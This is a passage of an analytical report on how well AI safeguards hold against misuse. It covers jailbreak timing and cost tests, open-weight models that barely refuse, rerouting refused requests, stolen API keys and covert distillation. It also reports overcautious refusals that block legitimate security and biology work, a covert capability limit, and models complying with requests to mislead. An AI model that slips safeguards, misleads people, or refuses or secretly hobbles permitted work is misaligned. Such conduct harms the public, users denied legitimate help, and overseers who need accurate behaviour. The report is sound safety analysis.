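AISI checked this with data from a public competition it ran with the security company Gray Swan AI, in which people tried to attack a range of models. It compared the average success rate of selected attacks on each model with the model's score on GPQA, an exam of graduate-level science questions. A straight-line relationship with exam scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in attack success rates between models (R² = 0.097).

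Davies reports that the more capable models did slightly better. Even this weak link may be partly due to money, since companies that can afford to train the best models can usually afford to defend them too.

GPQA is a limited measure of ability, and Davies himself calls it flawed. Its multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics do not test whether a model can carry out a long task. It also no longer separates the leading models. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gives five models GPQA scores between 90 and 96%, but four of them scored from 21 to 57% on a test of building software exploits.

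A poor measure of ability makes any link with robustness look weaker than it is. If GPQA scores had a correlation of only 0.7 with true ability and the rest was noise, the corrected R² would be 0.097/0.7², or about 0.2, which would still leave about four fifths of the variation unexplained. Understanding may still help, but the result suggests that something else matters more. AISI adds that a more capable system can be easier to attack if its defences have not improved along with the model.

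### How long experts need

AISI also measures how long its specialists take to find a universal jailbreak for a system. The table combines figures from AISI and Davies.

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological requests | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | About 40 |
| Recent systems from different developers, biological requests | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours | About 10 |
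| One model, other harmful requests and biological requests | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours | About 30 |

The last row is the best evidence that general ability is not the main cause, because both times are for the same model. Its developer had defended it well against one kind of request and poorly against the rest.

AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort and money a company puts into building, testing and deploying them. Companies also decide which of their systems get the strongest defences. The later system in the first row was released after several companies had added further training, real-time monitoring and faster repair of known weaknesses.

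Effort probably doesn't fully explain the last row. AISI notes that misuse may be easier to prevent in areas with few harmless uses, because the company can block more requests without annoying its customers. Few people need detailed help with dangerous viruses, but many programmers ask about security flaws. A company that put equal effort into both areas might still be less able to prevent misuse for hacking.

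The times are rough, as Davies admits, because they depend on what the testers already know. For the 10-minute system in the first row, the testers used an attack that was already public. A beginner would need far longer, at least until somebody published a working method. Testers eventually got past the safeguards on every system AISI had tested by late 2025, so even the strongest safeguards in the table only delayed them. Davies expects attacks to become more sophisticated as defences improve.

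Tests from 2026 still show large differences. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research non-profit FAR.AI, compares how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models, tested under identical conditions. The safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while those on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. This does not overturn AISI's finding, because a model that holds in one test may still break in a longer or better-funded one. But a criminal group could easily afford $300, and a system that costs much more to break would at least deter casual attackers.

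The gap between developers persisted into November. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons. That chance was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, whose reports are dated one day apart. If attempts were independent, ten attempts would produce at least one success about 44% of the time against Gemini and 13% against GPT-6.2 Astra. A fourfold difference between two such recent models is hard to explain by ability.

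### GLM-5.2 and the closed models

None of these tests matched the systems on ability beforehand. A closer comparison is possible with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, because CAISI measured both its abilities and its refusals.

CAISI used a method from school testing that estimates question difficulty and model ability together. On the resulting scale, a model with a 400-point lead over another has ten times the odds of solving any given task. GLM-5.2 scored similarly to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 overall and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks. These overall ratings obscure considerable variation between subjects, as a comparison of its scores with those of two newer American models shows.

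| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate science exam (GPQA) | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% |
| Science olympiad problems | 74.5% | 79.5% | 79.0% |
| Rewriting software in another programming language | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% |
| Building exploits from known flaws | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% |

CAISI tested versions of the American models without their outer filters, which reduces the risk that refusals hid some of the models' ability. In science, GLM-5.2 is close to both. The five-point gap on the olympiad problems could be due to chance, since each score has a standard error of about three points. GLM-5.2 is clearly weaker in programming and hacking, so Opus 4.6 is the fair comparison there.

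The safeguard tests used the American systems as released to the public. In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models. Most of the difference probably comes from what the models refuse to answer, because models with such similar general science scores should not differ much in what they are able to answer. Those scores are, however, only an indirect measure of how much a model knows about dangerous biology.

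Whether GLM-5.2 refused cyber requests depended on how they were framed. It refused most of the 30 requests that CAISI wrote with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose, but none of ten tasks that asked it to build working exploits without stating a purpose. Publicly known jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, but its weakness was that it did not refuse some requests in the first place. AISI's testing times and FAR.AI's costs measure how hard refusals are to get past, so they would not detect a system that answers without being attacked.

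SaferAI, a safety non-profit, tested whether models would refuse offensive cyber and dual-use biology tasks. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, GLM-5.2 refused none of them, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it.

CAISI matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6, not the newer Opus 4.7, but the two Opus models may differ little in cyber ability. Anthropic had tried to hold back Opus 4.7's cyber skills, and thezvi judged the two models similar in this respect. SaferAI therefore seems to have compared two systems of roughly similar cyber ability, one of which refused nothing while the other refused nearly everything. This agrees with the earlier conspiracy experiment, in which GPT-5.2 declined to mislead people and three other leading models usually complied.

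Some of the difference comes from Z.ai's decision to publish GLM-5.2's weights, rather than from how it trained the model. CAISI downloaded the model and ran it on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai might use on its own service. This is the right setting for judging the risk, because an attacker can do the same. Anyone with the weights can also remove the refusals that remain, so CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. AISI likewise found its 2026 tests of open-weight models "largely unimpeded by safeguards", apart from occasional refusals by DeepSeek V4-Pro.

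Keeping the weights private does not guarantee better protection. In earlier tests, AISI broke the safeguards of open-weight models about as quickly as those of the less well-defended closed systems. The owner of a closed system can filter and monitor its use and fix weaknesses, but some owners had done little of this.

Z.ai took more precautions with its next model, GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company delayed publishing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. The journalists Baptista and Chen describe filters for risky requests, monitoring of the model's work and training to reject malicious tasks. They also report that critics doubt such measures would survive once people could download and alter the model.

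Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, so they had a strong incentive to test attacks that Anthropic had already learned to block. CAISI's and SaferAI's findings on GLM-5.2 point in the same direction, but an independent test would give a better estimate of the gap.

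### Why no reported case used Fable or Mythos

If strong safeguards prevent misuse, the best-defended systems should appear rarely in threat reports. Anthropic states that only one of the cases it published in September 2026, a case of illicit distillation, involved its Fable or Mythos-class models. It adds that Mythos has safeguards that greatly reduce its ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. Safeguards are one of several possible reasons these models rarely appear in the published cases.

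Restricted access is enough of an explanation for Mythos, because most criminals could not have used Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, and Mythos 5 returned in July to a set of American organisations, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*.

Fable 5 is the more interesting case because it runs on the same underlying model as Mythos 5, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, but the public can buy access to it. However, the public had Fable for only about 65 of the roughly 270 days covered by the September report, which runs from December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic released it to the public on 9 June, according to Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026).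 The company suspended it three days later, after the US government imposed export controls, and restored it on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

As a rough calculation, suppose Fable received a quarter of all use of Claude while it was available (an invented figure). It would then account for about 6% of use over the whole period. If each of the six hacking groups had a 6% chance of using Fable, there would be a 69% chance (0.94⁶) that none of them used it, even if safeguards had no effect. For all 37 published cases other than distillation, the chance that none involved Fable falls to about 10%, which suggests some further cause but doesn't establish one. An operation that ran for months had more chances to try Fable than this calculation assumes, while one that Anthropic shut down in the spring had none.

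Safeguards are also a poor explanation for Fable's absence from some kinds of misuse. According to Anthropic, Fable's cyber classifiers block dangerous hacking requests but do not cover fraud without malware. Separate classifiers may cover some of that fraud. Yet the fraud and propaganda operations did not use Fable. They may not have needed it, since older models write scam messages and political posts well enough.

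Price and usage limits probably discouraged some people. Search Engine Journal reports that Fable came back with a 50% usage limit. But price matters less to criminals when someone else pays for their access. According to Anthropic, one suspected ShinyHunters affiliate ran further attacks for about three weeks using an access key stolen from a victim.

Anthropic's records also leave out misuse it did not find. Someone skilled enough to get past Fable's classifiers might also know how to avoid attention afterwards, although Anthropic monitors use separately from the classifiers. The records could also count some attempts on Fable under another model, because when Fable's biology classifier blocks a request, Anthropic sends it to a less capable model, which may then answer it.

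The distillation case shows that determined outsiders got access to a model of this class. Copying a model mostly involves asking it many ordinary questions, which a filter for cyberattacks isn't designed to block.

Safeguards probably contributed to the absence of hacking on Fable. The better evidence for this is FAR.AI's test, in which Fable's safeguards held while those of two competitors failed. Anthropic's own count is weaker evidence because the model's short time on the market could also explain the absence. Comparing how many hacking attempts Fable and Opus each received and blocked over the same weeks would be more useful.

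### The cost of strictness

A system could get a perfect score on harmful requests by refusing everything. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) therefore introduced a safety index that combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, giving more weight to refusals. The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, which avoids the hardest judgments.

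If a safety score averages how often a system refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones, the weight given to each can decide which system looks safer. Suppose one system refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 60% of harmless ones, while another refuses 85% and answers 98%. The first system scores higher only if refusing harmful requests counts for more than about 73% of the score. That weight might be reasonable for biological weapons, where one successful misuse could be catastrophic, but it would be hard to defend for phishing.

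Fable shows what a strict policy blocks in practice. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four groups:

- Prohibited uses, such as ransomware and stealing data, which the classifiers should always block.
- High-risk dual uses, including penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a client's network) and writing exploits. Anthropic acknowledges that security professionals do this work every day, but blocks it until it can better identify them.
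- Low-risk dual uses, such as scanning public systems. It expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction.
- Benign uses, such as debugging, log analysis and responding to an attack, which it blocks only by mistake.

Anthropic deliberately blocks some harmless requests as a precaution. It sets a "safety margin" around dangerous requests, so a request must look clearly safe to get through, and it made this margin wider for Fable than for earlier models. The wider margin blocks more disguised attacks but also more legitimate work.

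Anthropic applies a more selective rule to finding software flaws. It tries to block the discovery of flaws that other widely available models could not find, and to allow the rest because defenders need to find flaws too. Under this rule, the right level of strictness depends on what competitors offer, so a search that Fable should block today could become acceptable once several other models can do it.

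Strict safeguards can also block legitimate users during an emergency. In July 2026, a commercial model refused to help the AI company Hugging Face investigate a breach of its systems, so the company used GLM-5.2 instead, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). The gaps in safeguards that looked like a fault in CAISI's tests were useful here. SaferAI's unfinished test on Opus 4.7 is a smaller example, since a safety organisation measuring cyber risk also has a legitimate reason to ask for such help.

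In biology, the best measure of how often models refuse harmless questions comes from SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026). Experts with doctorates wrote 542 questions and sorted them into three groups: the most dangerous topics, which models should refuse; risky research, which verified scientists should be able to discuss; and related biology that should be open to everyone. One Anthropic model answered only about 37% of the harmless questions in October 2026 and 57% in early November, while most of the other scores SecureBio tracked stayed flat. Many of the harmless questions come close to a dangerous topic, so the model would not refuse ordinary schoolwork this often. But even in November, a biologist asking questions like these would have gotten no answer to more than 40% of them.

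A 20-point shift within weeks also shows how quickly a system's behaviour can change after release. Anthropic had already narrowed Fable's biology classifier in August so that it would block many fewer harmless requests. Measurements of strictness need dates because a comparison between two systems can go out of date even if neither company trains a new model.

An open refusal at least tells users that they have hit a limit. Goldman reports that Fable launched with a covert limit on its use for AI research, and that Anthropic withdrew the policy after researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". A hidden limit like this would also distort comparisons between systems of equal ability, because testers would mistake a safeguard for a lack of skill.

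Identity checks could reduce how often safeguards block legitimate work in both security and biology. A company that knew which customers were authorised testers or virologists could answer them fully and stay strict with everyone else. Anthropic says it blocks penetration testing on Fable because such controls are lacking, and SecureBio assumes in its middle group of questions that somebody will build them.

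## What happens when misuse moves to another system

A penetration tester who cannot prove her identity to one AI company can take the same request to another, and so can a criminal. This possibility is the basis of an argument that safeguards on any single system achieve little:

- Another system of about equal ability exists.
- That system is less well guarded.
- Users can find it and run it at a cost they can bear.
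- One developer's safeguards therefore change little.

All of this is clearly true of the deadline email, but it is harder to judge for a long intrusion. Less guarded systems exist, since open-weight models refuse far fewer harmful requests than the best-defended closed ones. Closed models can also serve as alternatives, as FAR.AI cheaply broke the safeguards on two leading ones. It is less clear whether the alternatives are capable enough for an intrusion and how easily people can switch to them.

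### How far open-weight models trail

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking ability. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The tasks ranged from those suited to a data analyst with no security training to those that normally need ten years' experience. AISI then looked for a closed model with a similar success rate and counted the months between the two release dates. The open-weight models trailed by 4 or 5 months on these tasks, while open-weight models from January to September 2025 had trailed by 6 to 10 months.

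The gap was larger on long attacks. In ten runs at The Last Ones, the simulated company network with 32 steps, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the leading models for hacking. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, and AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long attack.

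Other measurements give similar figures. In late 2025, AISI used outside data to put the lag in general ability at four to eight months. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well overall as a model from six months earlier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares the later GLM-5.3 with other models using Epoch AI's index of hacking tests. The newest comparison, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), covers an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

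| Open-weight model | Closed model it matched | Kind of test | Lag | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | Short cyber tasks | 5 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | Short cyber tasks | 4 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Long attack simulations | Just under 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | Overall ability | About 6 months | CAISI |
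| GLM-5.3 | Leading closed models of the time | Index of cyber tests | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | Three newer attack simulations | 4 months, or 5 until the weights came out | AISI |

Developers tend to rate their models more highly than independent testers do. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test that CAISI wrote. A model may have seen the answers to a public test during training, so lags calculated from public tests may be too short. AISI may have slightly overestimated the lag, since it made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models.

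AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a leading model can complete has doubled every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four months behind can manage tasks about 55% as long as the leader's, and a model seven months behind about 36%. That difference seriously limits someone attacking a large network, but it probably doesn't matter to someone who wants a single script.

The lag also depends on how often a model has to succeed. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in July, three months after Claude Mythos Preview. It succeeded in only one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best closed models. A criminal who can attack many companies might therefore have waited only three months for an open-weight substitute, while a spy targeting one ministry would have waited longer.

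With its July estimate, AISI warned that open-weight models might not match the unusually large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made that spring. Kimi K3.1 Pro has now matched Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, on three simulated networks with stronger security than The Last Ones. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had already solved Zero Energy, which KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* calls the hardest hacking test AISI has built. AISI concludes that openly available models have improved while the gap has broadly held. Most criminals never had access to Mythos 5, so Kimi K3.1 Pro increases the hacking ability available to them.

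### What it costs to switch

Open-weight models are often cheaper as well as less guarded. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI calculated that a run of 100 million tokens on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, it found that Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

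For the price of one run with Opus, an attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 71 times. The extra runs help if the model's failures are partly bad luck, but not if it always stalls at the same step because it lacks a skill. The cost per success is therefore more useful than the cost per run. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that each success cost about $42 with Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI did not have to modify the model or get past any refusals.

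A week after GLM-5.2 came out, hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how to use it, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. But Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios that many of the AI-generated exploits and malicious programs researchers had seen were not very good, and that few hackers yet had the skill to use AI on a large scale.

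Ready-made attack frameworks have since supplied some of that skill. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to these frameworks, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and their activity was noisy enough for defenders to detect easily.

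This is good evidence that open-weight models are adequate for attacking badly maintained systems, but weaker evidence that they can replace the best closed models against a well-defended target. The agency mentions open models and resold access together, without giving the share of attacks that used each.

### Users who switched

In February 2026, OpenAI noted that the people behind an operation may use different AI models at different stages. In one case, ChatGPT refused to support a campaign that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement was planning against a Japanese politician, now the prime minister. The user's status reports mentioned DeepSeek and Qwen, open-weight models that the user's unit ran on its own machines. According to OpenAI, the reports suggested that the campaign was under way within about two weeks of the refusal, in October 2025, and followed most of the original plan.

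ChatGPT's refusal withheld little in this case, because the user's request already set out six lines of attack and the wider effort had hundreds of staff. The campaign attracted almost no attention, and its YouTube videos had single-digit views. That isn't evidence that the refusal hurt the campaign, since most of the unit's other posts also got little response.

When one model would refuse a request, software can automatically send it to another, so users don't need to look for another model or even know that the first would have refused. In May 2026, Anthropic blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus spread more easily. The request came from a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform's developer had built a fallback that used a competitor's model for questions Claude would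 refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the developer returned within days and soon changed the platform to send sensitive biology questions to more permissive models from the start.

Anthropic does not claim that these scientists intended harm, so the case is evidence about switching rather than misuse. It also does not show whether the other models' answers were as good.

The researcher who studied avian influenza stayed with Anthropic but used two of its weakest models. Anthropic attributes this choice to the classifiers on its stronger models, which block such work, and estimates that the weak models helped far less than the strong ones would have. A switch to a much worse model is better described as a partial success for the safeguard, because the user keeps working but gets less help. Under the replacement argument, it would count as a failure, like any other switch.

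### Stolen and resold access

Anthropic describes a market in stolen access to guarded models. Criminals would have little reason to steal this access if unguarded models were always good enough. Thieves collect API keys, the codes that let a customer's software send requests to a model at the customer's expense. They sell the keys through brokers, often to resellers who offer cheap access and replace each key once they have used it up. The activist who attacked European political parties and media ran his campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys.

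This trade is weaker evidence of a preference for guarded models than it seems. A thief can sell a stolen key or use it for free computing, and stays hidden because the activity appears under the victim's name. Free computing alone could explain the choice, since a run that costs $85 on Claude and $46 on GLM-5.2 costs nothing on a stolen Claude key. Some of the resellers' customers also live in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models.

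One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold discounted "Claude" access but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole their account details. Any customers who didn't notice were presumably getting answers good enough for their purposes.

A stolen key also does not remove a model's refusals. The activist and the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used Claude despite its safeguards, although they could have used an open-weight model with almost none. The safeguards on the Claude models they used therefore cannot have greatly hindered what they wanted to do.

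Anthropic's account of GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal group that had previously broken into hotel booking and financial companies, provides better evidence of demand for ability. The group attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. Its stated goal was access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and it tried more than a dozen routes, all of which failed. That much effort suggests the group did not think it could download an equivalent model.

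The group may have wanted to sell the access instead of using it, but buyers would pay extra only if they also expected the model to be better than the alternatives. The group's effort suggests that at least some capable criminals do not see the newest closed models as replaceable, but it does not show how much such a model would have helped.

### Marginal risk

The replacement argument is closely related to the idea of marginal risk, which Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out in 2024 in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. The marginal risk of an open model is the risk it adds beyond what people could already do with closed models or with older technology such as search engines. To assess it, Kapoor and colleagues ask:

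- what the threat is
- how large the risk already is without open models
- what defences already exist
- what evidence there is that open models add to the risk
- how easily people could defend against the addition
- which assumptions the answer depends on

The findings on software flaws and sexual images that Narayanan and Kapoor cited in their 2024 essay came from this work.

Some comparison of this kind is necessary, because without it a critic could blame a model for every harm that a search engine already made possible. But the comparison becomes a problem when each developer applies it only to its own latest release.

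Small increases in risk from individual models can add up. Suppose attackers succeed in 10% of attempts with existing tools, and each of eight new models raises that rate by three percentage points. Each developer can truthfully say that its model added little, but together the models have more than tripled the success rate, to 34%. If the models are open-weight, the increase is also hard to reverse, because nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

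The method can even fail to attribute a harm to anyone. If two companies are about to release equally capable models, and either model would raise the attackers' success rate from 10% to 30%, each company can argue that its own release adds nothing because the other's is coming anyway. Both estimates of marginal risk are then zero, although the two releases together add 20 percentage points.

These objections are more about the choice of baseline than the idea itself. A company deciding whether to guard or release its own model should use the current baseline, because it needs to know what difference its decision will make given what others do. Anthropic's rule on finding software flaws with Fable uses this kind of baseline, since it depends on what other models can find. A government that can set rules for every company should also compare the total risk with a fixed point, such as the tools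 available in 2023.

Evidence that one developer's safeguards have little effect on misuse does not show that safeguards across the whole industry would also have little effect. If two companies sell equally capable models and only one has effective safeguards, a user it blocks can switch to the other and lose very little, but if both have effective safeguards, the user has to settle for something worse.

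### What delay gives defenders

Safeguards on the most capable systems can be useful even if models without safeguards will eventually catch up, because the lag gives defenders time to adapt, which is the "adaptation buffer" that AISI describes.

Suppose a guarded model can find a certain flaw in widely used software, and the first unguarded model able to find it arrives six months later. Defenders use the guarded model to find the flaw at once and start work on a patch. If writing and installing the patch takes three months, they finish three months before attackers can find the flaw. If it takes nine months, attackers have three months in which to exploit it. In general:

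months of exposure = patch time − lag, or zero if the lag is longer

| Lag before attackers have the ability | Exposure with a 3-month patch | Exposure with a 9-month patch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months | 9 months |
| 4 months | None | 5 months |
| 6 months | None | 3 months |

If the lag falls from six months to four, exposure stays the same with the quick patch but rises by two months with the slow one.

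Delay can prevent harm even if attackers get the ability eventually, because they can't exploit a flaw that has already been patched. Even when patches are slow, a lasting delay reduces the number of flaws that attackers can exploit at any one time. If guarded models reveal ten new flaws a month and each takes nine months to patch, attackers can exploit about 90 at a time with no delay and about 30 with a six-month delay.

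Other kinds of misuse have no equivalent of a patch. A bank that knows phishing emails will get better can improve its checks on payments and warn its customers, but some people will still click. In such cases, a six-month lag mostly just reduces harm during those six months.

The benefit also depends on defenders using the time, since the lag only delays the attack on a company that never installs the patch. KBY Technologies reports that the NCSC told IT teams in December 2026 to patch within hours and to reduce what they expose to the internet. Many organisations are far from doing this. According to Martin, the agency had said in November that standard security practice could prevent nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen.

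Finally, the time defenders have to prepare ends when attackers can use any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. If one leading company guards its best model badly, attackers do not have to wait for an open-weight model to catch up, and defenders may have almost no time, however well the other companies guard theirs.

### Copying guarded models

Developers of open-weight models may also shorten the lag through distillation, which means training their models on the answers of a more capable one. This is a standard technique when the more capable model's owner agrees, but Anthropic reports that seven Chinese laboratories did it covertly. It attributes the largest campaign, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, to Alibaba. It also attributes more than 23 million exchanges over the same months to Moonshot and more than 12 million in two weeks of July to DeepSeek.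 Anthropic competes with these companies, and the figures come from its own records.

According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek also secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own. Moonshot did this almost 300,000 times in ten days. A user who moved to Moonshot's Kimi to escape Claude's refusals might therefore still have been using Claude.

A model trained on another model's answers can gain some of the original's ability without the filters and monitoring around it. It is unclear how much this shortens the lag, because nobody has compared such a model with the one its developer would have built without the copied answers. In an experiment by Kaunismaa and colleagues, an open model learned from a guarded model's harmless answers, and the results suggest that the effect could be large.

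A model's safeguards may affect which abilities a copy of it gains. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios has alleged that Moonshot distilled Kimi K3 from Fable, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Fable's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so answers copied from it would contain little about exploits. This could explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests but never gained full control of a target through any of the 41 browser flaws in the joint evaluation by UK AISI and CAISI. The leading American models did so through 20 of the flaws on average.

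The explanation is plausible but unproven. Kimi K3 may have had too little specialised training, which probably also explains part of Claude Opus 5's weakness at exploiting the flaws it found. Anthropic's own research found that a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects, which suggests that the protection is limited. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 in simulated attacks only a few months later, although those tests did not repeat the one on browser flaws.

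Anthropic also observed that, before releasing GLM-5.3, researchers at Z.ai tried to copy Fable's hacking ability but gave up because its safeguards degraded the results. They switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, expressly because they thought those had weaker safeguards. They took solutions to hacking problems mainly from the other company's model and used Opus 4.6 mostly to grade them. GLM-5.3 then became the top open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index. Fable's safeguards apparently protected it from being copied, but they would have slowed GLM-5.3 more if the other company's model had been equally well guarded.
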